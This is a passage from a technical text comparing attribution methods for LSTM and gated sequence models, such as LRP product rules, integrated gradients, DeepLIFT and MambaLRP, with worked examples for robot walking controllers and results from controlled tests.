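Scores for sensors or pre-LSTM units have to go back through the gate's sigmoid to its input z. The score of z for the product gs is

$$
z \, \frac{\partial (gs)}{\partial z} = z\, g(1-g)\, s = z(1-g) \cdot gs .
$$

The score of z is thus z(1 − g) times the product. The doubling disappears, but other errors take its place.

| Gate value g | Its input z | Score of z, as a multiple of gs | Actual fall in gs if z were set to 0, as a multiple of gs |
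|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.20 | −1.98 | −4.00 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

The score measures a gate's pre-activation z against zero, where the gate is half open rather than closed. A half-open gate therefore scores zero, even though half the signal flows through it. An almost fully open gate scores close to zero because its sigmoid is saturated. The score of z never exceeds 28% of the product of gate and signal, and when the gate is nearly closed, the score has the opposite sign to that product.

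In the one-cell example, the input to the output gate is 2.20 and its score is 0.197. Adding the cell state's score of 0.027 gives 0.223, a quarter of the hidden state. So the scores in an LSTM can add up to much more or much less than the output, depending on where the backward pass stops. The size of the mismatch is of little use for identifying which units have inaccurate scores.

### Four rules for dividing a product

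Relevance propagation needs a rule for dividing the relevance R of a product between its factors. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* compares four rules. The last two columns below show the results of each rule for a gate of 0.9 and a signal of 0.8 or −0.8, with R equal to the product.

| Rule | Share of R for the gate | Gate and signal, s = 0.8 | Gate and signal, s = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 0 | 0 and 0.72 | 0 and −0.72 |
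| Proportional | g / (g + s) | 0.38 and 0.34 | −6.48 and 5.76 |
| Absolute | \|g\| / (\|g\| + \|s\|) | 0.38 and 0.34 | −0.38 and −0.34 |
| Half each | 1/2 | 0.36 and 0.36 | −0.36 and −0.36 |

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving all the relevance of a gate-signal product to the signal and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, by determining how much of the signal gets through. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product receives little relevance from the layer above and passes little on to the signal.

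*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* adds a mathematical argument based on deep Taylor decomposition, which approximates a unit's relevance with a linear expansion around a nearby point where the relevance is zero. A sigmoid gate is never zero, so the product of gate and signal can be zero only if the signal is. The nearest such point sets the signal's input to zero and leaves the gate unchanged, so the gate's term in the expansion is zero.

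The argument is weaker for the signal's share. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so in the one-cell example the signal's term is 0.9 × 1 × 3 = 2.7, three times the hidden state. According to the chapter, saturation causes this kind of mismatch, and the decomposition is exact if the LSTM uses the identity or a ReLU instead of tanh. For an ordinary LSTM, the expansion supports giving the gate nothing, but the cell's 0.896 comes from requiring conservation.

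The proportional rule uses the same fraction as the epsilon rule, as if the gate g and the signal s were added instead of multiplied. The fraction makes sense for a sum, where each term contributes part of the total, but neither factor in a product contributes a part on its own, and the network never computes g + s. When the gate and the signal have opposite signs and similar sizes, the denominator g + s is close to zero and the scores become huge. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, this rule needed a stabilizing term of 0.2, compared with 0.001 for the other rules.

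Taking absolute values prevents the explosion, but the shares still depend on the relative sizes of the gate and the signal, which may have nothing to do with their roles. The half-each rule treats the two factors symmetrically. Gradient-times-input gives each factor the full gs, so halving its scores gives the half-each rule exactly.

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) assigns no relevance to gates, citing earlier evidence that relevance propagation works poorly in LSTMs when gates are included. In tests on standard LSTMs, assigning all relevance to the signal also worked better than the other three rules.

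### Gates that determine when a memory is used

The main objection to ignoring gates is that a controller may use them to combine information. Suppose one unit stores a corrective torque, and another detects a push and opens the gate that releases the torque. If all the credit goes to the signal passing through the gate, the unit storing the torque gets all of it and the detector gets none, even though the robot would not have corrected its step without the detector.

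*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* shows this in a small game. An agent moves left or right along a line and can pick up a moneybag and coins. Coins count only if the agent collects them after the moneybag, and the reward arrives at the end of the episode. The researchers trained an LSTM to predict the reward from the sequence of events and actions, then propagated the prediction back to those inputs. When the gates received no relevance, the moneybag got none either. The proportional and half-each rules both assigned relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it.

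The network had learned to store the moneybag in memory and use it to open the input gate of a coin counter. Suppose three coins follow the moneybag and each adds 1 through the open gate. Assigning all the credit to the signal would give each coin 1 and the moneybag 0, even though the prediction would be zero without the moneybag. Splitting the credit equally between signal and gate would give each coin 0.5 and the moneybag up to 1.5.

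This result shows that the failure can occur, but not how common it is in a controller. The simplified LSTM had no forget or output gates, its input gates received signals only from memory, and new observations entered only as content. This design left little room for the moneybag to act in any other way. In a standard LSTM, a pre-LSTM unit acts through three gates as well as the candidate content. Giving the gates no relevance discards three of these four routes, so it could miss much of the unit's effect.

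None of the four rules can assign relevance to a gate for suppressing a signal. If the gate is at 0 and the signal is at 2, the product is 0 and there is no relevance to divide. Scoring the closed gate requires a nonzero reference value. If the gate averages 0.5 during normal walking and that average is the reference, its corrected score is (0 − 0.5) × 2 = −1, which equals the change in the product caused by closing the gate.

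### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Integrated gradients is a method that replaces the single gradient with an average. It moves all the inputs in a straight line from their reference values r to their present values x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the change in each input:

$$
s_j = (x_j - r_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)\, d\alpha .
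$$

Ancona and colleagues explain that the scores add up to the output minus the output at the reference point, a property called completeness. In the one-cell example, c moves from 0 to 3 with the gate fixed at 0.9, so the average covers the steep part of the tanh curve as well as the flat part, and the cell's score is the full 0.896. Averaging the gradient at the midpoints of five equal intervals is enough to get this score to three decimal places.

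Completeness fixes the total, but the split still depends on the reference values. For a product gs with both factors starting at zero, each factor gets half, as in the half-each rule. In the one-cell example, starting both the gate and the cell at zero gives the gate 0.693 and the cell 0.203. The gate gets more because the tanh rises early on the path and then stays flat while the gate keeps opening. If the gate's reference value is set to its present value, the gate gets nothing and the cell gets everything. Choosing between these rules therefore partly means choosing a reference value for the gate.

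Integrated gradients takes more compute than gradient-times-input because each point on the path needs its own forward and backward pass. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) used 30 points. At that number, explaining the 12 torques of one robot step would take 360 backward passes instead of 12. The points can also be combinations of activations that never occur in walking, where the controller's gradients may be unrelated to its normal behaviour.

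DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje proposed in the paper that recommends scoring logits, needs only one backward pass. In its simplest form, the Rescale rule, it replaces the slope of each activation function with the average slope between the reference input z̄ and the present input z:

$$
\frac{f(z) - f(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}.
$$

For tanh with a reference input of zero, the average slope is tanh(3)/3, the same ratio that relevance propagation uses, so the method corrects the saturated cell's score if the gate is held fixed. For a sigmoid, it works better than the plain ratio of output to input because it subtracts the sigmoid's value at zero. At z = 0.01 the plain ratio is 50.25, while the average slope from zero is 0.25. The method also removes the jump in the ReLU(x − 10) example. With a reference of x = 0, the input's score at x = 10.1 equals the output, 0.1, whereas gradient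 times input gives 10.1.

DeepLIFT does not satisfy completeness when a network multiplies values together. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). The output is 4 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, and 0 when both inputs are zero, so the scores should add up to 4.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, with the ordinary gradient at the product | 4 | 4 | 8 |
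| Integrated gradients | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |

DeepLIFT averages the slope of each ReLU, but it still passes the full score to both factors of a product. Ancona and colleagues advise against using this version of DeepLIFT in networks with multiplicative interactions, but it can be combined with one of the four product rules. According to Arras, Osman and colleagues, earlier tests found that the Rescale rule performed about as well as relevance propagation when both gave the full score of each product to the signal.

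### Repairs for newer architectures

Gates are also common in newer sequence models. Mamba, a state-space model, updates its memory h from the current input x and reads out a result y:

$$
h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .
$$

The network computes Ā, B̄ and C from the input at each step, so they act much like an LSTM's forget, input and output gates. The result y then passes through one more gate. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues started with plain gradient-times-input and found three places where the total relevance changes during the backward pass.

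Three components cause errors in gradient-times-input scores within a single time step. The first is the SiLU activation function, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. At an input of 2, it outputs 1.76, but the gradient-times-input score is 2.18. The second is the memory update, where the input affects the result both directly and through Ā, B̄ and C. The third is the final gate, which multiplies two functions of the same input and therefore doubles the relevance.

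Like the transformer method in the previous section, their repair, MambaLRP, treats certain quantities as constants during the backward pass. These are the sigmoid inside SiLU, the three memory parameters, and half of the final product:

$$
y = \tfrac{1}{2}\, z_A z_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\, [z_A z_B]_{\text{constant}} .
$$

Here z_A is the memory's output and z_B is the gate. This halves the gradient of y, which implements the half-each rule. With all three repairs, the scores add up to nearly the whole output, apart from the biases.

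To test the scores, the researchers masked parts of the input in order of score and tracked the predicted class's logit. Each number below is the area under the logit curve from masking the lowest-scoring parts first, minus the area from masking the highest-scoring parts first. Higher is better, and random scores give about zero.

| Version | Film-review sentences | ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
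| All repairs | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| No repair for SiLU | 1.94 | 4.62 |
| No repair for the final gate | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| Final gate treated as constant | 1.58 | 3.59 |
| No repair for the memory parameters | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Plain gradient-times-input | 0.08 | −0.02 |

Treating the memory parameters as constants gives them no relevance, as in the rule that gives everything to the signal, and this repair mattered most. Applying the same rule to the final gate restores conservation but did worse than leaving the doubling in place, so conservation is a poor guide to which rule ranks the inputs best. The rule likely does worse on the final gate because Mamba's final gate is the output of a SiLU, which can be much larger than 1 and carries content of its own. The tests cover only input scores in text and image classifiers, so they don't establish which rule is best for the hidden units of a walking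 controller.

The same technique works for an LSTM. In the one-cell example, treating o and the ratio tanh(c)/c as constants gives the cell its full 0.896. Halving the gradient of the product instead would give the cell and the gate 0.448 each. A researcher can run both versions with little compute and see which units change rank.

Each new type of layer used to need its own rules for propagating relevance. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, define rules for 47 basic operations that make up layers, such as additions and matrix multiplications. Their method, DynamicLRP, follows the graph of operations that PyTorch already records for computing gradients, but that graph doesn't store everything relevance propagation needs. For example, the derivative of a + b is 1 for both terms, so computing gradients doesn't require storing a and b, but their values determine how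 to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, and then divides the relevance.

The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks, including a Mamba model. DynamicLRP scored 1.46 on 1,000 images in a masking test similar to the one for MambaLRP. This matched a specialised method for vision transformers, while gradient-times-input scored about zero. DynamicLRP processed about 10 images a second, compared with 60 for gradient-times-input.

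An operation counts as covered if a rule exists for it, even if that rule doesn't suit the network. None of the 15 networks was an LSTM, and the 47 operations include multiplication but neither tanh nor the sigmoid. Rules for those two would be easy to add, since activation functions can pass relevance back unchanged. Multiplication is harder because the operation is the same whichever factor is the gate. To give all the relevance to the signal, the software would have to work out which factor came from a sigmoid.

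Some rules also lose the sign of a contribution at an addition. Lee and Millan Arias illustrate their approach with a rule that splits relevance in proportion to absolute values. In the LSTM update from the first section, the old cell state contributes 1.8 and the new content contributes −0.2, for a total of 1.6. If the relevance to be split is also 1.6, this rule assigns 0.16 to the new content, although the new content lowered the cell state. The epsilon rule assigns it −0.2, keeping the sign that a researcher needs to tell whether a unit drove a torque or opposed it.

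## Errors across time: memory and feedback through the environment

Scores computed within one time step don't show where the hidden units' values came from or what the action led to. Suppose someone pushes the robot at step 100. The push changes the observation, the network stores part of that change, and the torque at step 110 may depend on what it stored. The controller's torques at steps 101 to 109 also move the body, which affects the observation at step 110. A hidden unit's contribution to the torque therefore depends on whether we count effects through the network's memory, through the body's movement, or both.

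### Three contributions of the same unit

Let r be the network's recurrent state (h and c together, in an LSTM), x the observation, a the action and q the physical state of the body. One step of walking is then

$$
r_t = F(r_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad a_t = A(r_t), \qquad q_{t+1} = \Phi(q_t, a_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = O(q_{t+1}).
$$

The current-step contribution counts only the effect of the incoming state on the action at the same step. Its gradient is

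$$
\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial r_{t-1}} = A'(r_t)\, J_t, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial F(r_{t-1}, x_t)}{\partial r_{t-1}},
$$

where J is a table showing how each unit of the new state responds to each unit of the old one.

The unrolled contribution goes back k steps. Unrolling a recurrent network means writing out a copy of it for every time step, which turns the loop into one deep network. The gradient is a product of one J per step, with all observations kept at their recorded values:

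$$
\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial r_{t-k}} = A'(r_t)\, J_t\, J_{t-1} \cdots J_{t-k+1}.
$$

The closed-loop contribution lets the observations change too. A small change dr at step t − k alters the action, which alters the body and then the next observation. The changes spread according to

$$
\begin{aligned}
dq_{\tau+1} &= \Phi_q\, dq_\tau + \Phi_a\, A'(r_\tau)\, dr_\tau \\
dr_{\tau+1} &= J_{\tau+1}\, dr_\tau + K_{\tau+1}\, dq_{\tau+1},
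\end{aligned}
$$

where Φ_q and Φ_a are the derivatives of the body's next state with respect to its present state and the action, and K is the response of the recurrent state to the body's state through the sensors. The body starts unchanged, so dq is zero at step t − k, and the resulting change in the action is A′(r_t) dr_t. In all three cases, the score is the unit's activation times its gradient.

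Rush and colleagues mark the recurrent state as requiring a gradient and then backpropagate once from the torque. This treats the state as a fresh input, so the resulting scores measure its contribution at the current step. Keeping a record of earlier steps would add scores for earlier states and observations, but it wouldn't change these scores, because the derivative with respect to the incoming state doesn't depend on how the network arrived at that state. Even then, the scores would omit effects that pass through the body unless the software could also differentiate the physics.

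A controller with one memory unit m shows how much the three can differ. It has to bring a position x to zero:

$$
m_t = 0.5\,m_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad a_t = -0.5\,m_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t .
$$

| Step | Position x | Memory m | Action a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The memory was empty before step 1. The action to explain is the last one, −0.25.

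| Contribution | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Current step | m₂: −0.25, x₃: 0 | −0.25 |
| Unrolled to step 1 | m₁: −0.125, x₂: −0.125, x₃: 0 | −0.25 |
| Closed loop from step 1 | m₁: +0.25, x₁: −0.5 | −0.25 |

All three accounts add up to the action, but m₁ has a negative score in the unrolled network and a positive one in the closed loop. Suppose m₁ were 0.1 higher. If the positions stayed as recorded, 0.025 of the extra memory would remain at step 3 and lower the action by 0.0125. In the closed loop, the extra memory also lowers the first action by 0.05, so the position at step 2 is 0.05 lower, which cancels the extra memory left at that step. The position is still 0.05 lower at step 3, so the controller raises the action by 0.025.

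The current-step contribution is suited to identifying which stored values the network is using now, and the unrolled contribution to identifying which earlier observations produced those values. Whether a unit helped the robot stay upright depends on the closed loop of controller and environment.

### Why scores from different steps don't add up

Like scores at different layers, scores for the recurrent state at successive steps all account for the same action. In the example, m₃ and m₂ each have a score of −0.25, and m₁ has −0.125. Adding them gives −0.625, two and a half times the action, because the sum counts the same signal again at each step it passes through. This overstates the importance of long-lived memories, since a cell that holds a value for 50 steps would receive up to 50 scores for storing it once.

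Observations are different because each one adds new information. The unrolled scores of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are −0.125, −0.125 and 0, which add up to the action of −0.25. A valid total can therefore combine the scores of the observations from a stretch of time with the score of the recurrent state at the start of that stretch, which accounts for everything earlier.

A researcher may also compute current-step scores for many actions and average them. The average reasonably summarizes how the controller works over a stride, but it isn't a contribution to any one torque. Signed scores can also cancel when the torque reverses direction. To explain a whole movement, it is better to define a single output, such as the hip torque summed over the recovery, and differentiate that.

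### How old signals fade

The cell state of an LSTM follows c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t. If we ignore the effect of the old cell state on the gates and the candidate, the gradient along the direct path from one cell state to a later one is the product of the forget gates in between:

$$
\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-k}}\bigg|_{\text{direct}} = f_t\, f_{t-1} \cdots f_{t-k+1}.
$$

The controller of Rush and colleagues acts every 20 milliseconds, so 50 steps take one second.

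| Forget gate at every step | Gradient left after 16 steps (0.32 s) | Gradient left after 50 steps (1 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00002 | less than 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.9 | 0.185 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.851 | 0.605 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sometimes this fading is real forgetting. If a cell held a value of 2 fifty steps ago and its forget gate has been at 0.9 since then, about 0.01 of that value remains. Setting the old value to zero would change the present one by about 0.01, which matches the score, so the observation no longer matters, at least along this path.

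The network may still hold the information in another form. It can copy a value to a different cell, or rewrite it at every step through the candidate. It can also store a memory by settling at one of several stable values. For example, a unit with h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t) and no input can rest at about 0.96 or −0.96, so it can store the sign of an earlier input for as long as nothing disturbs it. But the slope at either resting point is only 0.17 per step. After 16 steps, the gradient with respect to the old state is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, although starting from −0.96 instead of 0.96 would have reversed the unit's present value. The gradient is correct about small changes, since the unit returns to 0.96 after any small disturbance, but the stability that preserves the memory also makes the score vanish.

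Near zero, the same unit has a slope of 2, so a small disturbance doubles at each step until the unit saturates. Gradients can therefore be very large while the network is settling into one of two states and almost zero once it has settled. Researchers have measured the loss of old signals, called vanishing saliency, in recurrent networks on tasks where they know which input matters.

Walking controllers may hold a rhythm in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) compared an LSTM policy with a memoryless one by feeding both recorded observations with extra delay in the joint readings. The LSTM kept a steady gait of 5.3 cycles a second with up to 320 milliseconds of extra delay. The memoryless policy's frequency varied between 6.6 and 7.5 cycles a second, and at the longest delay its thigh command swung only about a third as far. The paper attributes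 the difference to a limit cycle, a repeating orbit to which the network's state returns after a disturbance. Delayed joint readings are still rhythmic, so the test doesn't prove that the LSTM would keep stepping without rhythmic input. If the paper is right, however, a disturbance can fade and still leave a lasting shift in the timing of the steps. A network could then rely heavily on its recurrent dynamics even if an old state gets a low attribution score.

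Researchers usually cut off the unrolled network after a fixed number of steps during training, and Rush and colleagues used 16. According to *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (2023), this prevents vanishing and exploding gradients over long sequences, but a short cutoff can limit the temporal patterns that the model learns. The state still carries past the cutoff, so the cutoff doesn't limit memory. An attribution study can unroll the network over more steps than training did, but it then has to store more activations.

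### When the body cancels the action

Even a perfect account of what drove an action may reveal little about the robot's movement. Take a memoryless controller that returns a position to zero with

$$
x(t+1) = x(t) + a(t), \qquad a(t) = -0.5\,x(t).
$$

The first action from x(0) = 4 is −2. The gradient-times-input score of the position is 4 × (−0.5) = −2, so the position accounts for the whole action. We then add a disturbance of 0.4 to that action only.

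| Step | Position, undisturbed | Position, disturbed | Difference | Difference if the later actions are replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.0625 | 0.075 | 0.0125 | 0.4 |

The later actions change by −0.2, −0.1, −0.05 and so on, which adds up to −0.4 and cancels the disturbance. The last column shows the case without feedback, where the later actions keep their recorded values. The derivative of the position at step n with respect to the first action is 1 without feedback and 0.5ⁿ⁻¹ with it.

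The feedback cancels large changes too. Removing the first action leaves the position at 4 instead of 2 at step 1, but the difference shrinks to 0.0625 by step 6. A signal can therefore have a large score for an action that barely affects the body's final position.

If a unit instead adds 0.1 to every action, the position settles at 0.2 rather than zero, because the controller only halves the error at each step while the unit keeps adding to it. Rush and colleagues' ablations measure this kind of sustained change in the closed loop, since they hold ablated units fixed from the start of a trial until the robot has recovered or fallen. Their scores, however, cover single steps. This difference could be one reason they found low scores for pre-LSTM units even though ablation identified some of them as critical.

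Feedback can also amplify disturbances. If the controller above used a factor of −2.5 instead of −0.5, each step would multiply the error by −1.5, and a small disturbance would grow. The same may happen in a robot that is about to fall, since a slightly different torque can determine whether a foot lands in time to catch the body.

### Differentiating the simulator

A differentiable simulator computes the derivatives of the physics as well as the motion, so a backward pass could start from the robot's sideways displacement half a second after a push and go back through the body, the sensors and the network to a hidden unit at the moment of the push. This would give the unit's closed-loop contribution directly. Without such a simulator, a researcher has to change the unit's activation, rerun the simulation and compare the results, which takes at least one extra run per unit.

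The main difficulty is physical contact. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) studies gradients for training controllers, but the problems it describes also apply to attribution. In one example, a ball is thrown towards a wall. A slightly higher throw can clear the wall and travel much further, but the derivative of the distance on either side of this threshold does not reflect the jump.

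They reduce the problem to a step function, whose output is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. When random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the input, the average output at the threshold rises at a rate of about 0.4, because raising the input makes the noisy value more likely to exceed the threshold. But the derivative is zero in every individual run. Because the runs agree perfectly, a researcher who checked only their spread would trust the wrong answer.

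Many simulators replace the jump with a steep ramp. This makes the derivative correct on average, but only because a few runs land on the ramp and have enormous derivatives. A small batch is likely to miss all of those runs, a problem Suh and colleagues call empirical bias. Stiff contacts cause problems even without this bias. When Suh and colleagues simulated one block pushing another, gradients from the simulator worked better than estimates from random trials if the contact was a soft spring, but worse if the spring was 100 times as stiff. In chaotic systems such as a double pendulum, the derivatives also grow as the simulation gets longer.

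*Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024) reports that gradient variance grows exponentially after contact, and its method cuts simulated trajectories off at that point. A walking robot makes a new contact several times a second, so an attribution that stopped at each contact would cover less than a stride.

More recent work suggests that the jumps are not always the main problem. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the earlier experiments and confirmed the bias in tasks with collisions and friction. In the stiff pushing task, they expected bias but found high variance instead. They then trained controllers for a cart with a pole, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant", with contacts made 50 times stiffer for the hopper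 and 10 times stiffer for the ant. Weighting the two kinds of gradient estimate by their variance at each step was enough to get good results without a special test for jumps. *End-to-End and Highly-Efficient Differentiable Simulation for Robotics* (2024) reports that simulator gradients made training more sample-efficient than a standard method without them, but warns that these gradients can become highly unstable in stiff scenarios.

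These results are less reassuring for attribution than for training. Training averages gradients over many simulated runs, so it can tolerate a lot of noise in each. An explanation of one fall relies on the gradient of a single run. A researcher could average over slightly different pushes, but the result would explain the typical outcome of such pushes rather than that fall.

### RUDDER

Another approach is to design the network so that its memory is easy to attribute. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) does this to help agents learn from delayed rewards. If a game gives a reward only at the end, the agent has to work out which earlier actions earned it. RUDDER trains a separate LSTM to predict the total reward from the whole sequence of states and actions. It then divides the prediction among the time steps and gives the agent each step's share as an immediate reward.

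Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose contribution over sensitivity because sensitivity can miss actions that were relevant to the reward. They considered integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and a simpler method. In the simpler method, the LSTM predicts the final reward at every step, and each step receives the change in the prediction as its credit. If the prediction starts at zero and is then 2, 2, 7 and 6, the steps receive 2, 0, 5 and −1, which add up to the final prediction of 6.

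For relevance propagation, they designed a special LSTM. Its forget gate is always 1, its memory starts at zero, and its cell input z is always positive, so contributions can't cancel. New observations enter only through z, as in the LSTM for the moneybag game. The final cell state is therefore a plain sum, c_T = Σ i_t z_t, where i is the input gate. Going back one step, the epsilon rule with ε at zero passes the fraction c_{t−1}/c_t of the relevance to the older cell state. Over several steps these fractions multiply to c_t/c_T, so the relevance of the input at step t is

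$$
R_{z_t} = \frac{i_t z_t}{\sum_\tau i_\tau z_\tau}\, R_{y_T},
$$

where R_{y_T} is the relevance of the cell's final output. If three steps add 0.2, 0 and 0.6 to the cell and the output's relevance is 10, they receive 2.5, 0 and 7.5. The age of an input makes no difference. With the gates treated as constants, gradient-times-input would divide the credit within a cell in the same proportions, since every z_t has the same derivative apart from its gate. Saturation of the final tanh would shrink all the scores in the cell by the same factor.

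The design doesn't solve the problem of gates that receive no credit, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that this may lead to inconsistencies. They also describe a problem they call explaining away. If a late state already summarizes earlier events, as a running score does, the LSTM can predict the reward from that state and ignore the actions that earned it. To prevent this, they give the network the differences between successive states. A robot's sensors pose the same problem, because the roll rate several steps after a push still reflects the push. The controller may respond only to the current roll rate, in which case an unrolled attribution will credit the latest reading rather than the one that first registered the push.

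In three artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than all the methods it was compared with. Its results were more modest on 52 Atari games, where its average score over the last ten training games was higher than the baseline's on 29 and lower on 23. It improved scores considerably on four games selected for their delayed rewards.

These experiments all used differences between predictions, so they do not test relevance propagation or gradient-times-input. They are also only indirect evidence that the contributions were accurate. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward leaves the best policies unchanged even if the shares are wrong. This is useful for learning, but it means that an agent can succeed with poor attributions.

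The LSTM designed for relevance propagation would be hard to use in a walking controller. Its inputs are positive and it has no forgetting, so its memory can only grow. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use negative biases to slow this growth. The growth is manageable in a game that ends, but a robot that walks for an hour takes 180,000 control steps at 20 milliseconds each, and its controller needs to forget most of them.

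## Controlled tests on recurrent networks

A task where researchers know the right scores in advance tests an attribution method more strongly than RUDDER's learning results do. The 2019 study by Arras and colleagues used one of the simplest such tasks, adding or subtracting two numbers.

### Two numbers hidden in a sequence

The network reads a sequence of number pairs. In most pairs, the first entry is zero and the second is a random distractor. At two random positions, the first entry is a relevant number and the second is zero. The network then has to output either the sum of the two relevant numbers or the first minus the second, depending on the task. If the relevant numbers are 0.9 and 0.5, the correct attribution scores for subtraction are 0.9 and −0.5, with zero for every distractor. Older versions flagged the two numbers with separate markers, which Arras and colleagues left out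 because it isn't clear what score a marker should get.

Each network was an LSTM with a single memory cell and 17 learnable parameters, including a linear output layer without a bias. The researchers trained the networks on sequences of 4 to 10 pairs and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 pairs. About half of the addition networks and a third of the subtraction networks learned the task, and the researchers kept 50 accurate networks for each task. These networks' answers are almost exactly right, so a badly wrong attribution score is probably due to the attribution method.

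The table shows the correlation of the scores with the first and second number, and the share of the total absolute score that fell on the two relevant positions. All values are percentages averaged over the 50 networks. Contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs, splits each activation into a part due to one chosen input and a part due to everything else.

| Method | Addition: first, second | Addition: share | Subtraction: first, second | Subtraction: share |
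|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 99.96, 99.95 | 99.7 | 97.9, −98.8 | 98.3 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 99.995, 99.995 | 99.95 | 98.5, −99.3 | 99.3 |
| LRP, half each | 29.0, 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7, −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, absolute | 7.0, 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2, −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8, 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1, −8.4 | 15.0 |
| Setting the input to zero | 99.99, 99.99 | 99.8 | 99.0, −69.0 | 25.4 |
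| Contextual decomposition | 99.997, 99.997 | 99.9 | −25.9, −50.0 | 49.4 |

Gradient-times-input and the signal-take-all rule passed both tests, but the proportional rule failed badly. On subtraction, it placed no more of its scores on the two relevant numbers than an even spread would have, which is about 15% for two positions in a sequence of 13 or 14.

The half-each rule also did poorly, although for a single product its scores are exactly half those of gradient-times-input. The difference grows over time because the half-each rule gives the forget gate half of the remembered value's relevance at every step, leaving less than 0.1% on the direct path after ten steps. The rest goes to the gates and then to their inputs, which include the distractors. In gradient-times-input, the gradient is instead multiplied by the forget gate's value, which can stay close to 1, and very little of the gradient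 passes through a saturated gate.

### Why a linear task suits the method

The function n₁ − n₂ has a slope of 1 with respect to the first number and −1 with respect to the second everywhere. Multiplying these slopes by the inputs gives n₁ and −n₂, which are the right scores. The number of sigmoids and products in the LSTM doesn't matter, because the derivative depends only on the function the whole network computes, and training has made that function almost linear over the range of the data.

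The straight line also helps explain why gradient-times-input passed the subtraction test while setting the inputs to zero failed it. Every training sequence contained two relevant numbers, and Arras and colleagues suggest that the network does not work properly when one is missing. Gradient-times-input never removes a number from the sequence. It takes the slope at the real input and extends the line to zero, which gives the right answer in this task.

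Either of two small changes to the task would make the method fail. If the network had to output tanh(5(n₁ + n₂)), the numbers 0.8 and 0.7 would give an output of 1.00, but each would get a score below 0.00001. If it had to output the product of the two numbers, each would get a score of 0.56, the whole output. The same saturation and double counting occur inside LSTMs, but neither is visible in the adding task because they don't show up in the network's overall function.

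The correlations also don't depend on the reference value. Measuring each number against 0.75 instead of zero would give the same correlations, since subtracting a constant doesn't affect them. Another measure in the study does depend on the reference being zero, because it compares the sum of the two scores with the output. On addition, the typical gap between the sum and the output was about 0.05 for gradient-times-input and 0.001 for the signal-take-all rule.

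Arras and colleagues consider passing this task necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method where the right scores are less clear. A method that can't find two numbers in a network with one memory cell is a poor choice for a controller with 128, so failures are informative. Passing is much weaker evidence because the task is linear. Whether passing is even necessary is debatable for the deletion method, because its scores accurately reflect what the network does when a number is missing. They are wrong only as an account of how the network reached its answer on the complete sequence.

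### Deleting words from film reviews

The second experiment used a trained network on a nonlinear task. A bidirectional LSTM sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 46% accuracy. Arras and colleagues scored every word in 1,849 sentences for its contribution to the correct class, then deleted up to three words per sentence and measured how the accuracy changed.

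They deleted the highest-scoring words first from sentences the network had classified correctly, which should lower accuracy. They deleted the lowest-scoring words first from sentences it had misclassified, because words with negative scores should be the ones that misled the network. In the table, 0 is the change in accuracy from deleting random words, and 100 is the change from choosing words by how much deleting each one alters the probability of the correct class.

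| Method | Highest-scoring words deleted | Lowest-scoring words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient-times-input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half each | −3 | 3 |

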